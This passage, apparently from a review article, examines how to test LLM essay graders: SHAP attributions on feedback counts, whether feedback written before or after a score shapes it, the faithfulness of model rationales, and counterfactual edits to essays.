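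Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such results. Its items include what the analyst used as a baseline, how the method treats unknown features and how stable the values are. The Mathew study reports none of these. Even a study that satisfied all ten items for its XGBoost proxy could reveal little about GPT-4, because the checklist doesn't cover how well one model stands in for another.

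A simple stability test would be to retrain each proxy on many random samples of the essays and see whether the same count ranks first each time. Another option is to remove one count, retrain the proxy and see how much R² falls. This test has the opposite weakness. In the example with three proxies, removing either kind of praise doesn't lower R², so both look useless. *Feature Importance* (2023) compares this approach with Shapley values and concludes that Shapley values sometimes reduce the distortion from correlation but don't fix it. The safest solution is to remove or credit similar counts as a group, although this no longer ranks the traits within the group.

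### Separating the wording from the traits

The Mathew counts can't separate the wording from the traits, because every feature combines a trait with a tone. But the researchers could use their existing data to train one proxy on only the total numbers of praise and criticism mentions, and compare it with the proxy that uses all the counts. If both predict held-out scores equally well, knowing which trait each comment is about adds nothing to the prediction. The ranking of traits in the SHAP charts would then be very weak evidence of how the grader scores.

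For a comparison with human trait scores, Task 7 is the best place to start because two raters scored all four traits. The design would use three groups of predictors:

- **Traits:** the human scores for ideas, organization, style and conventions, averaged over the two raters.
- **Essay measures:** length, readability and the number of language errors, which Mathew and colleagues have already calculated.
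- **Tone:** the share of praise among all the praise and criticism mentions, whatever trait they concern.

The analyst would train proxies on each group alone, on each pair of groups and on all three together, then test every proxy on the same held-out essays. The important result is how much R² rises when a group is added to the others.

| Result on held-out essays | What it would mean |
|---|---|
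| Traits predict the scores well, and tone adds almost nothing | The scores follow the traits much as the raters see them |
| Tone adds a lot to the traits and essay measures | The score and the wording share something that the raters' scores lack |
| Traits add nothing to tone | The tone already reflects whatever the human trait scores can predict |
| Essay measures add a lot to the traits | The scores depend on length, readability or errors differently from the raters' trait scores |
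| Nothing predicts the scores well | The scores are noisy, or they depend on something unmeasured |

The analyst could have the model score every essay twice. If the two sets of scores agree closely, noise doesn't explain the last result.

Adding tone to the human trait scores will probably explain much more of the variance in the LLMs' scores. On Task 7, GPT-4's scores correlate at 0.39 with the first rater's, so that rater's total explains only about 15% of their variance (0.39²). This figure is low partly because the human scores are noisy. Dividing it by 0.72, the correlation between the two raters, corrects for the noise if their errors are independent and similar in size, but raises it only to about 21%. For Llama 3, the figures are 24% before the correction and 33% after. Four separate trait scores may explain more than one total, but they will probably still leave much of the variance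 for tone to explain.

This does not show that GPT-4 rewards praise, because GPT-4 may judge organization by a different standard from the raters and report its judgment accurately. Taking the score and feedback from the same reply can also inflate the apparent importance of tone, since a model that happens to be lenient in one reply may give both a higher score and warmer comments. The analyst could avoid this by taking them from separate runs.

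The analyst could also have the model score each trait in a separate request, in further runs, and add those scores to the analysis. If tone then adds nothing, the original scores and the wording probably both reflect how the model rates the traits. If tone still adds a lot, a general impression becomes a more plausible explanation. Showing that the wording itself changes the score would take an experiment.

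### Equal weights in the total

In the Task 7 and DREsS rubrics, the total is the sum of the trait scores, which limits what "importance" can mean. Mathew and colleagues print 13 model totals with their trait scores, across three essays, and every total equals the sum. GPT-4, for instance, gave the puppy story 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7. Three essays are too few to show that the models always add correctly, but if they do, one more point for conventions raises the total by as much as one more point for ideas, and there is no hidden weighting for SHAP to find.

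SHAP values can still be very unequal. For a model that multiplies each feature x by a fixed weight β and adds up the results, Kumar and colleagues derive the SHAP value of a feature, assuming that the features are independent:

φ = β × (x − average x)

If the features are the trait scores themselves, every β is 1. The SHAP value is then the trait score minus its average, and the mean absolute SHAP value measures how much the trait score varies.

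Suppose a grader gives half of the stories 1 point for organization and the other half 3. The average is 2, so every story is one point away from it and the mean absolute SHAP value is 1. For conventions, the grader gives 90% of the stories 1 point and the rest 2, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.18. Organization looks more than five times as important as conventions, although both traits have the same weight.

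The published SHAP values are even harder to interpret because they are for counts of comments, not trait scores. A count can get a low value because the trait score hardly varies or because the word list misses many of the comments, and a high value because it stands in for other traits.

This last explanation probably applies to Llama 3. The count of praise for organization has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.17 on Task 7, where the organization score runs from 0 to 3. If the count predicted the total only through the organization score, that value could be no larger than the score's average distance from its mean. This distance is at most 0.5 if all the scores are 1s and 2s, and at most 1 if they run from 1 to 3. Reaching 1.17 would require many 0s along with many 2s and 3s, which is unlikely because most models' totals cluster around the middle of the scale. The count's SHAP value therefore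 probably reflects other traits as well, so the chart is weak evidence that Llama 3 gives organization special weight.

The researchers could check this without SHAP, since they asked the models for trait scores. They could report how much each trait score varies and whether praise of organization predicts the organization score better than the ideas score.

Only on Task 1, which has a holistic score and no published SHAP results, could a grader really give the traits unequal weights.

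### Exact attribution when the scoring rule is known

When the rule for combining judgments is known, Shapley's method can divide the credit exactly, without a proxy. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this for rubrics made up of yes/no checks. A language model answers every check, and a piece of work passes only if all the answers are yes. The features are the checks, so a smaller set of features is a shorter rubric, and the stored answers determine its verdict.

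The Shapley value then divides the credit for a failed report equally among the checks that fail it. If one check fails the report, it gets all the credit, and if three do, each gets a third. The shares are equal because the checks are added in random order. The verdict changes when the first failing check is added, and each failing check is equally likely to be first. Asgari and colleagues illustrate this with a four-check rubric and five reports, each labeled as flawed or correct.

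| Report | Label | Failed by | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Flawed | A | A gets 1 |
| R2 | Flawed | A, B | 1/2 each |
| R3 | Flawed | B, C, D | 1/3 each |
| R4 | Correct | D | D gets 1 as blame |
| R5 | Correct | None | None |

The labels separate credit for catching flawed reports from blame for failing correct ones. The Mathew analysis doesn't separate helpful effects from harmful ones, so a trait with a large SHAP value could move the score toward the human score or away from it.

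Check B has more credit (0.83) than check D (0.33), but deleting B changes no verdict, because other checks also fail R2 and R3. Deleting D lets the correct report R4 pass. So even an exact Shapley value doesn't measure the effect of removing the feature. Asgari and colleagues therefore also count unique catches, which are flawed reports that only one check fails. When they had language models revise rubrics without labeled examples, the models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame.

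Asgari and colleagues' method assumes that the answer to one check doesn't depend on which other checks are in the rubric. They tested this by grading the same checks in shorter and longer rubrics. Between 2.1% and 3.5% of the answers changed, about the same as when they repeated the grading (0% to 3.2%). Trait scores may be less independent, since Sunkavalli found that asking for each competency separately roughly halved the halo. Asgari and colleagues also warn that a check with no credit may still be necessary, because the labeled reports may not contain the flaw it is meant to catch.

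The same approach works for Task 7 and DREsS, where the human and model totals are both sums of trait scores, so the gap between them divides exactly among the traits. For the puppy story, GPT-4's total is 5 points below the rater's, with 1 point each from ideas, organization and style and 2 from conventions. For the DREsS essay about exercise, GPT-4's total is 2.5 points above the instructor's, with 1 point each from content and organization and 0.5 from language. Averaging these gaps over all the essays would show which traits make a model harsher or more lenient than the raters, but not why GPT-4 gave the puppy story only 1 point for conventions.

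## Finding out whether the feedback shapes the score

Praise and scores can rise together because the praise raised the score, because the model wrote praise to match the score, or because both reflect the model's assessment of the essay. If the model writes the score before the praise, we can often rule out the first explanation.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It chooses each token based on the prompt, the essay and the tokens it has already written. Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, express this for an essay grader as a product of probabilities. In slightly simplified form, it is

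P(answer) = P(y₁ | E) × P(y₂ | E, y₁) × P(y₃ | E, y₁, y₂) × …

E is the essay with its instructions, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. If y₁ is the score, its probability depends only on E, because the explanation doesn't begin until y₂. Stopping the model right after the score wouldn't change it.

The prompt Mathew and colleagues published has the model give the score before the explanation. If the model keeps to that format, the praise in its explanation can't have raised that essay's score. The explanation can still be accurate, since the model may have assessed the essay's organization before writing anything, and that assessment may have influenced both the score and the explanation.

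### A grader that picks the score first

Suppose a grader rolls a die for each persuasive letter, records the result as the score and then writes that many compliments. A proxy trained on the number of compliments would predict every score perfectly, even for letters left out of its training data. The average letter gets 3.5 compliments, so a letter with six has a SHAP value of +2.5 and a letter with one has −2.5. SHAP would attribute all the differences in scores to the praise, although the die alone determined them and deleting every compliment would leave the scores unchanged.

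Do and colleagues created similar data for a different purpose. They gave Llama 3.1 70B student essays with the scores people had assigned and asked it to justify each trait score in one sentence. For a short piece about patience that had scored 2 out of 6 for organization, the model wrote that the essay lacked a clear and logical structure. Running the praise and criticism analysis on these sentences would probably show that praise goes with higher human scores and criticism with lower ones. But the raters never saw the sentences, which Llama wrote years after the scoring.

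*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) measured how closely feedback follows a score given to the model that writes it. GPT-5.1 wrote feedback on ASAP essays using the human scores and the rubric, the scores alone, or the rubric alone. A smaller model trained for the purpose then judged how well each comment matched the rubric's description of the essay's score. Feedback written with both the scores and the rubric matched best for 64% of the essays, compared with 27% for the scores alone and 9% for the rubric alone. So giving GPT-5.1 the score helped it write matching comments more than giving it the rubric did. This is good evidence that a score can shape the feedback that follows it.

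### Hidden reasoning and trait-by-trait answers

The argument from order has two gaps in the Mathew study. The first concerns GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model that writes a hidden draft before its visible answer, and so before the score. This draft may well contain the same compliments that later appear in the feedback. Evaluative wording could therefore have influenced GPT-5 mini's scores, but only through the hidden draft, where the researchers could not count it. The other five models don't write such a draft.

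The second gap affects all six models. For Task 7 and DREsS, the published template doesn't show where the trait scores and comments go. The argument from order holds if the models wrote the total first, but they may have written it after all the trait comments. The argument is therefore strongest for Task 1, the only set without published SHAP results.

Even if the model answers trait by trait, its comments could influence the total in only a few ways. Suppose it scores ideas, organization, style and conventions in that order and writes each score before its comment. Praise for the ideas could then raise the other three scores but not the score for ideas. The comment on conventions could affect only the total, and it has no effect if the model adds up the trait scores, as it did in the printed examples. Mathew and colleagues could settle how the answers were laid out by checking their saved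 outputs.

Two studies of models trained to score essays suggest that long trait-by-trait answers can make later scores less reliable. In one, Do and colleagues trained T5-large, a small language model with 770 million parameters, to write a score and then a rationale (a short justification) for one trait at a time. Its scores agreed with human scores at an average QWK of 0.711. When the model covered all the traits in one answer, the average fell to 0.454, though they tested this on only one of their five splits of the data. They suggest that as the answer gets longer, predictions become unstable and the model loses information about the essay.

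Chu and colleagues trained two models to give a score and feedback for each trait, with an overall score at the end. One model, Qwen3 8B, had a QWK of 0.712 on the overall score after training on scores alone and 0.661 after training with good feedback. They attribute this drop to the overall score having no rubric or feedback of its own, but the long text before the overall score could also be responsible. Neither study shows that praise for one trait raises the score for the next, because neither varied the praise.

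### Reversing the order

An obvious experiment is to ask for the feedback before the score. Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024) did this in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*. They tested Mistral 7B, a small model for its time, on all eight ASAP essay sets without training it. The prompts asked for a score alone, or for a score with feedback or an explanation either before or after it.

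Chu et al. and Do et al. reversed the order in scorers they trained on human scores. The table shows the average QWK with the human scores.

| Grader | Score only | Score, then text | Text, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and colleagues: Mistral 7B, feedback | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| Stahl and colleagues: Mistral 7B, explanation | 0.529 | 0.513 | 0.533 |
| Do and colleagues: T5-large, trained | 0.664 | 0.711 | 0.682 |
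| Chu and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, trained | 0.528 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| Chu and colleagues: Qwen3 8B, trained | 0.689 | 0.692 | 0.656 |

Stahl and colleagues conclude that scoring benefits from writing feedback first, but their best result with text before the score is only 0.004 QWK above asking for the score alone, even though the score-only prompt didn't include the rubric. The comparison also changes more than the order, because each result uses the persona and wording that worked best for that type of prompt in preliminary tests. On average, giving the model a persona, such as an educational researcher, changed QWK by up to 0.03, more than reversing the order did.

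The effect also varies widely between essay sets, which the averages don't show. On the two ASAP tasks in the Mathew study, writing feedback first lowered agreement, from 0.510 to 0.388 for the letters about computers and from 0.449 to 0.385 for the stories about patience. On set 5, where students answer a question about a text they have read, it raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.622. Reading tasks have more definite right answers, so working through the answer first may help more there than with a story.

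The trained scorers did worse when the text came first. For T5-large, QWK fell on all eleven traits, by between 0.006 (conventions) and 0.099 (voice). Qwen3's losses were mainly on content, narrative quality and keeping to the question, while organization and conventions barely changed.

Much of the drop probably comes from how these scorers were trained. Models that already knew the human scores wrote the rationales and feedback in the training data, so a scorer that writes the text first learns to infer the score from comments that already reflect it. When it grades a new essay, it has to write the comments without knowing the score, and any mistake in them can affect the score. Do and colleagues give a similar reason, that the rationale has no score to anchor it. If this is right, the generated text influences the score in these systems and usually makes it less accurate.

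Text written after the score can also affect scoring, but only through training, because the score for a new essay is already fixed when the rationale begins. Training T5-large to write a rationale after each score raised its QWK from 0.664 to 0.711, because this training adjusts the same network that produces the score. Do and colleagues describe the scorer as learning to choose scores that it can justify.

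The argument from order also works in reverse, since a score can't influence feedback that the model has already written. Stahl and colleagues had Mistral rate the helpfulness of its own feedback from 1 to 10. Feedback alone averaged 8.96, feedback followed by a score 8.27, and feedback after a score 8.04. Most of the drop occurs even when the score comes last, so differences in the prompts must have caused that part, probably the request for a score. Mistral's ratings are a rough measure of helpfulness and have a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings.

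### Reasoning before the score

Reasoning models always write something before the score, so they are a natural test of whether that writing shapes it. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared seven models on 30 emails about climate change, written in Chinese by American college students. Each model saw sample answers with scores, then scored the emails from 0 to 6. OpenAI's o1, the only reasoning model, had QWKs of 0.66 and 0.58 with the two human raters. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in a hidden draft, had 0.86 and 0.90.

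Part of the gap comes from o1's harsher scoring. Its average score was 3.10, compared with 3.73 and 4.07 for the two raters. The formula that relates QWK to correlation gives correlations with the raters of about 0.77 and 0.82 for o1, and about 0.87 and 0.93 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's are still higher, but the sample is only 30 emails and the two models differ in more than their reasoning. Both models are also old. For the newer GPT and Claude models in the OpRaise experiments, the way of reasoning mattered more than any other part of the prompt.

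None of these experiments measures the effect of praise. QWK can stay the same even if half the essays go up a point and the other half go down, so researchers would have to compare the two scores for each essay to see how much the text matters. They would also have to vary the tone of the text to see whether praise matters.

### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it sounds like a good reason for the score, and faithful if it names what produced the score. A teacher can easily judge plausibility by reading the essay and the comment, but judging faithfulness requires testing the grader.

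Hua and colleagues measured something closer to plausibility: how similar each model's rationales are to those of one human rater. They used a program that turns texts into vectors and compares their directions. Their tables mostly show that the rationales are less similar when the scores match, although they conclude the opposite.

| Model | Similarity when the scores match | When they differ by one point |
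|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| o1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |

The differences are small and most averages cover only 10 to 19 emails, so they don't show that disagreement makes rationales more alike. But they also don't support the claim that matching scores come with matching reasons. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the raters' scores, yet its rationales were among the least similar to the human ones. The similarity measure is also crude. It would probably rate "the email is well organized" and "the email is badly organized" as similar because both are about organization. Before measuring similarity, the researchers also deleted all non-English characters, including any Chinese phrases that the rationales quoted from the emails.

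*From Scoring to Explanations* (June 2026), the study of ratings for classroom teaching, tests faithfulness much more directly. It uses 6,005 transcript segments, each covering 15 minutes of an elementary mathematics lesson. An expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for how well the teacher's feedback extended the students' thinking. The researchers used 4,775 segments for training and 1,230 for testing.

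They compared two kinds of scorers. Eight were smaller language models, such as BERT and DeBERTa, trained on the expert ratings. They applied SHAP to these models, treating each transcript sentence as a feature. The other nine were openly available LLMs, which scored the transcripts from a prompt with one example for each rating. In a separate request, they gave each LLM the transcript with numbered sentences and a score, and asked it to list the ten sentences that had influenced the score most.

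The researchers then deleted the ten chosen sentences one at a time, starting with the most important, and had the scorer rate what was left. If the explanation is faithful, the rating should change. They repeated the test with random sentences of similar length. The table shows the six scorers for which they report both tests. Each shift is the published average per deletion multiplied by ten, and a positive number means the rating fell.

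| Scorer | Who chose the sentences | Shift after ten deletions | Shift after ten random deletions | Standard deviation of the scorer's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | The LLM | 0.39 | −0.04 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The LLM | 0.17 | −0.08 | 1.60 |
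| Mistral Small | The LLM | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

All of the shifts are small on a seven-point scale, and the largest is for an LLM with its own list. Across all 17 scorers, the average shift is almost the same for SHAP (0.18 points) and the LLMs' lists (0.17). But the trained models rate nearly every segment close to 4, so a small shift means more for them. Dividing each shift by the standard deviation of that scorer's ratings gives an average of about 0.6 for SHAP and 0.17 for the LLMs.

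The better comparison applies both kinds of explanation to the same scorer. When the researchers deleted the sentences chosen by the LLMs from the input of three trained models, the ratings moved much less than when they deleted the sentences chosen by SHAP. When they deleted SHAP sentences, calculated for the trained models, from the input of three LLMs, the first deletion often made the LLM's rating jump, and further deletions added little. On average, SHAP and the LLMs had only one or two of their ten sentences in common.

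The researchers conclude that SHAP is more faithful and that LLM rationales are unreliable as explanations of scores. For the trained models, the evidence supports this fairly well. For the LLMs, there are several reasons for caution:

- The request for the ten sentences described the score as an expert's, although a model had produced it. The LLM was therefore explaining what it took to be someone else's judgment.
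- The published shifts are averages of rises and falls, which cancel out. Deleting a sentence that counted against the teacher raises the rating, so a list could be very faithful and still have an average shift near zero. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this.
- The trained scorers were poor. The best had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as giving every segment the median rating. SHAP may explain such a model faithfully and still reveal little about what makes a lesson good.
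- Deleting sentences breaks up a conversation, which may affect LLMs in ways that have nothing to do with the importance of the sentences.

The study also concerns sentences in the transcript that the scorer reads, whereas the praise in the Mathew study is in the grader's own feedback. Its result gives reason to doubt that an LLM's comments on an essay reveal why it gave the score, but it doesn't test whether those comments changed the score.

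### Scorers that read the comments

In some systems, the scoring model reads generated comments along with the essay, so the comments can influence the score. Chu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale Behind Essay Scores*, had GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1 8B write a rationale for each trait from the essay and the rubric. A smaller model trained on human scores then predicted the trait scores from the essay and the rationales.

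How much rationales improve scoring depends on the scorer. With GPT-3.5's rationales, the average QWK on the ASAP essays rose from 0.695 to 0.708 for T5 and from 0.626 to 0.695 for Flan-T5, a related model. The researchers also trained scorers on the rationales alone. On nearly all traits, most kept over 80% of the agreement they reached with the essays alone. The exception was Pegasus, a model built for summarizing, which kept only 40% to 50%.

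So an LLM's comments contain much of the information needed to predict human scores, but they include both observations and verdicts. The LLM might write that the letter gives three reasons and supports only one, then call the support weak. The scorer could use the count of reasons, the word "weak" or both. Researchers could test this by removing the evaluative words from the comments, keeping the observations and measuring how far agreement with human scores falls.

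A stricter design would have one model extract evidence for each criterion, such as quotations from the letter, and a second model score the letter from that evidence alone. A teacher could then check each quotation against the letter. Praise could still influence the score if the first model added verdicts to its quotations, so the format would have to exclude them. Even then, the first model could favor a letter it rated highly by choosing its best passages.

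The *FeedEval* system uses feedback to train essay scorers. GPT-5.1 writes eight versions of the feedback for each essay and trait, and three small models rate them for how specific, helpful and consistent with the rubric they are. The best version becomes training material. Training on the best feedback instead of the worst raised average QWK from 0.562 to 0.580 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.676 to 0.692 for Qwen3 8B. But when the trained scorer grades a new essay, it writes each trait's score before the feedback on that trait. The gains therefore show that better feedback improved what the scorers learned, not that comments raise the score of the essay they describe.

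This filtering also favors feedback that matches the rubric's description of the human score. A scorer trained on such examples should learn to write warm comments after high scores and critical ones after low scores. If someone repeated the Mathew analysis on this scorer and found that praise and scores rise together, the result would mostly confirm that the training had worked.

### Changing the comments directly

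The most direct test would be to edit the feedback before the model gives its score. The model would first write feedback on an essay without scoring it. Researchers would then write a warmer and a harsher version with the same observations, put each version back into the unfinished answer, and let the model add the score. For example, "It gives three reasons, and only the first has an example" could become "It gives three good reasons, and the first even has an example" or "It gives three reasons, but only the first has any example at all". If the warmer versions get higher scores on average than the harsher ones, the tone of the feedback influences the score. Researchers could compare this effect with the effect of substance by also testing a version that keeps the original tone but changes one observation.

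This is easy with open models such as Llama, because researchers control all the text the model continues. With a closed model, they may have to paste the feedback into a new request, and the model would then react to someone else's comments instead of its own.

A simpler version of the test needs no editing. A model with some randomness in its output can write feedback and then a score for the same letter fifty times. If warmer feedback tends to be followed by higher scores, by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the text of the feedback, because the letter and the prompt stay the same. It could still come from what the feedback says about the letter rather than its tone, so the edited copies remain the better test. If the model gives the score first, the same correlation would mean that a randomly high score led to warmer comments.

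Either version would show whether feedback can shape a score when the model writes the feedback first. A positive result would matter to teachers who ask for comments before a grade, and it would make the hidden drafts of reasoning models more worrying. For the persuasive letters in the Mathew study, the order would still imply that feedback did not shape the scores of five of the six models, because those models had no draft and the prompt asked for the score before the feedback.

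## Changing the essay or the wording around it and scoring again

In real essays, good organization tends to come with good grammar, greater length and a confident tone, so it is hard to tell from existing scores which of these raises a model's scores. Researchers can test one quality by changing it and keeping the others the same. For example, they can shuffle the sentences of a student's letter without rewording any of them. If the model then gives the letter a lower score, the drop must come from the sentence order or from chance. Repeated scoring shows how much chance contributes.

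### How to run the test

The researcher chooses one trait, say organization, and makes a counterfactual copy of the letter that differs only in that trait. The model scores both versions several times, because its output can vary for the same input. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured this variation in LLM judges, language models prompted to evaluate any kind of text, by having them choose the better of two answers. When given the same prompts twice, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their choice in about 9% of cases on one of the two question sets. So if an edit appears to change 15% of such choices, only about 6 percentage points are due to the edit.

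In an invented example, a model scores a letter on three traits from 1 to 6, five times as written and five times with the sentences shuffled.

| Trait | Original | Shuffled | Change in average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 | −1.4 | 0.28 |
| Content | 5, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 | −0.2 | 0.32 |
| Conventions | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3 | −0.2 | 0.32 |

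The standard error is roughly how far the change would stray by chance if someone repeated the whole exercise. The drop in organization is five times its standard error, while the other two changes are smaller than theirs. The model noticed the shuffling and took off points for the right trait. If all three scores had fallen by 1.4, the shuffling would have lowered the model's general opinion of the letter, and the organization score would say little about organization in particular. (A small drop in content could be fair, since a jumbled argument is harder to follow.)

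Scoring one letter a thousand times gives a very precise answer, but only for that letter, so the researcher needs many letters more than many repeats. Asking for each trait in a separate request also helps limit the halo effect.

Whether an edit should raise or lower a score depends on the rubric. *SANE* (2026), a paper on automated tests for LLM judges, gives the example of adding relevant detail to a text, which should lower its score for concision but can raise its score for coverage. Researchers should therefore write down the expected change for each trait before running the test.

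They should also have people check the copies. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, had Llama 3.3 70B make 104 copies of 26 strong responses from a Taiwanese English exam, each damaged on one trait. Two trained raters compared each copy with its original and named the damaged trait correctly every time. But the raters knew that only one trait was meant to be damaged, so they could have named the main fault while missing smaller ones elsewhere.

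### Eight kinds of counterfactual essay

*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) uses altered essays to test whether a scorer responds to the rubric's criteria. Earlier researchers had mostly altered essays to trick scoring programs, for instance by adding irrelevant lines. Wang, Hu and Zhao compared five rubrics, four of them from major English tests, and found that all five covered conventions, language complexity, and organization. They then changed essays in eight ways, using simple programs to add errors or shuffle sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo to correct errors or make the language simpler or more complex.

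The table shows the average change in score for 1,100 TOEFL essays scored from 1 to 5. DeBERTa was trained on thousands of scored essays, while the other three models were only given a prompt. The last column comes from a separate test with 200 ELLIPSE essays. Three annotators read GPT-4 Turbo's feedback on both versions of each essay, without seeing the essays themselves, and judged whether the change was detectable.

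| Change to the essay | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Detectable in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 | 72% |
| Misspell words | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 | 68% |
| Break subject–verb agreement | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 | 48% |
| Swap words within sentences | −1.24 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 | 80% |
| Make the language more complex | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 | 100% |
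| Make the language simpler | −0.27 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 | 32% |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 | 40% |
| Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 | 20% |

DeBERTa agreed with the human raters much more closely than GPT-4 Turbo, with a QWK of 0.74 against 0.38, but its scores barely changed when all the sentences of an essay were shuffled. High agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a scorer takes organization into account. Wang and colleagues conclude that the LLMs' scoring is closer to the rubrics because their scores respond to all three concerns.

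That is true relative to DeBERTa, but the LLMs' response to organization is small. GPT-4 Turbo took off 0.29 points for an essay in random order and 0.80 for one with misspelled words. A human rater would probably take off more for the random order. The study doesn't test this, because it checks whether scores change in the direction the rubrics imply but doesn't compare the size of the changes with human scores for the altered essays.

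It is also debatable whether a grader should reward complex language. In one example, the rewrite changed a student's plan to "work hard to get money" into "diligently strive to generate income". Many teachers would prefer the original, once corrected. Rubrics do ask for a broad vocabulary, so Llama 3 70B may be following them very literally when it adds 1.19 points for complex language. The rewriting may also have changed more than the vocabulary. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, the complex versions scored 0.76 against the originals, while the versions that were only corrected scored 0.94.

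The feedback column shows that the annotators could detect a completely shuffled essay from GPT-4 Turbo's comments in only 20% of cases. Wang and colleagues suggest one likely reason, that GPT-4 Turbo also recommended better organization for the original essays. If other graders do the same, counting the criticisms of organization in their feedback is a poor way to judge how well organized an essay is. The sample is small, apparently 25 essays for each kind of change, and covers only English learners in grades 8 to 12.

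Wang and colleagues had the models give one overall score per essay. They could not check whether misspelled words lower the organization score too.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Errors and style in essays still strongly affect the scores newer models give, sometimes against instructions. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 20 short argumentative answers and rewrote each with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded them from 1 to 10. The prompt told both models to judge only the content and not to penalize grammar, style or informal language.

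| Rewriting | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

Taking off points for errors was correct in Wang's study, where the rubrics cover them, but it broke the rules in the study by Jadhav and colleagues. The penalty for informal language was also very uniform. The published average and effect size fit a pattern in which 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points from Llama. The same kinds of rewriting made little difference to scores on math and programming answers. However, 20 essays written by the researchers are a narrow basis for conclusions, and rewriting an argument in slang can make it less precise. Jadhav and colleagues scored each version only once, with almost no randomness in the models' output.

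*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* tested a scoring system for short answers about workplace and student conflicts and found it much less sensitive to errors. Randomly replacing, deleting or inserting 30% of the characters made the text barely legible but lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 5. In this system, GPT-5 models check an answer for specific behaviors, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a simple formula fitted to human ratings turns the findings into a score. This design may protect against irrelevant errors better than telling a model to ignore them, though the models and the task also differ from those of Jadhav and colleagues.

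Duplicated text lowered this system's scores, but *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) found that it raised those of a DeBERTa essay scorer. So we can't assume that findings about trained scorers apply to prompted LLMs, or the other way around.

The evidence on whether newer models respond to substance is less encouraging, but most of it comes from outside essay grading. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) reports that damaging a research paper's contribution, soundness or presentation lowered an LLM reviewer's overall rating by at most 0.07 on a ten-point scale. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, judged pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. Its verdict changed in the intended direction for 38% of pairs and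 in the wrong direction for 18%.

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model treats the traits separately. A language model represents text as lists of numbers called activations. For each trait, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between intact and damaged exam responses. Adding the difference for grammar to a model's activations should have roughly the same effect as repairing the grammar.

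In a test on 25 open models, adding the difference for a trait raised the scores of responses damaged on that trait by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average, for five of the six traits. Adding another trait's difference worked almost as well. For example, adding the vocabulary difference helped a response with bad grammar about as much as adding the grammar difference did. Across all comparisons, the matching trait had an advantage of 0.007 points, less than 2% of the effect. Even in the quarter of cases with the most reliable measurements, the effect was 0.67 points for the matching trait and 0.61 for a different one.

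These models seem to have something like a single measure of overall quality, which a change in any trait can raise or lower. That would explain why trait scores rise and fall together, and reading much into any one trait score would then be misleading. But all 25 were small base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and their scores correlated only weakly with human scores (0.41 for the median model). The graders that teachers use may separate the traits better. Huang and colleagues also point out that human raters' trait scores tend to move together, so the models may have learned this pattern from people.

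Wang's finding about errors and style holds up fairly well for later LLMs, except in systems designed to guard against it. The finding about organization needs a new test on current models.

### Adding praise or criticism and leaving the writing alone

The other kind of experiment keeps the writing the same and changes what the grader reads about it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with answers to 4,500 questions on subjects such as math, science and medicine. They attached a note to each answer saying, for example, that it had been carefully revised or that most reviewers had found it unhelpful. Seven LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

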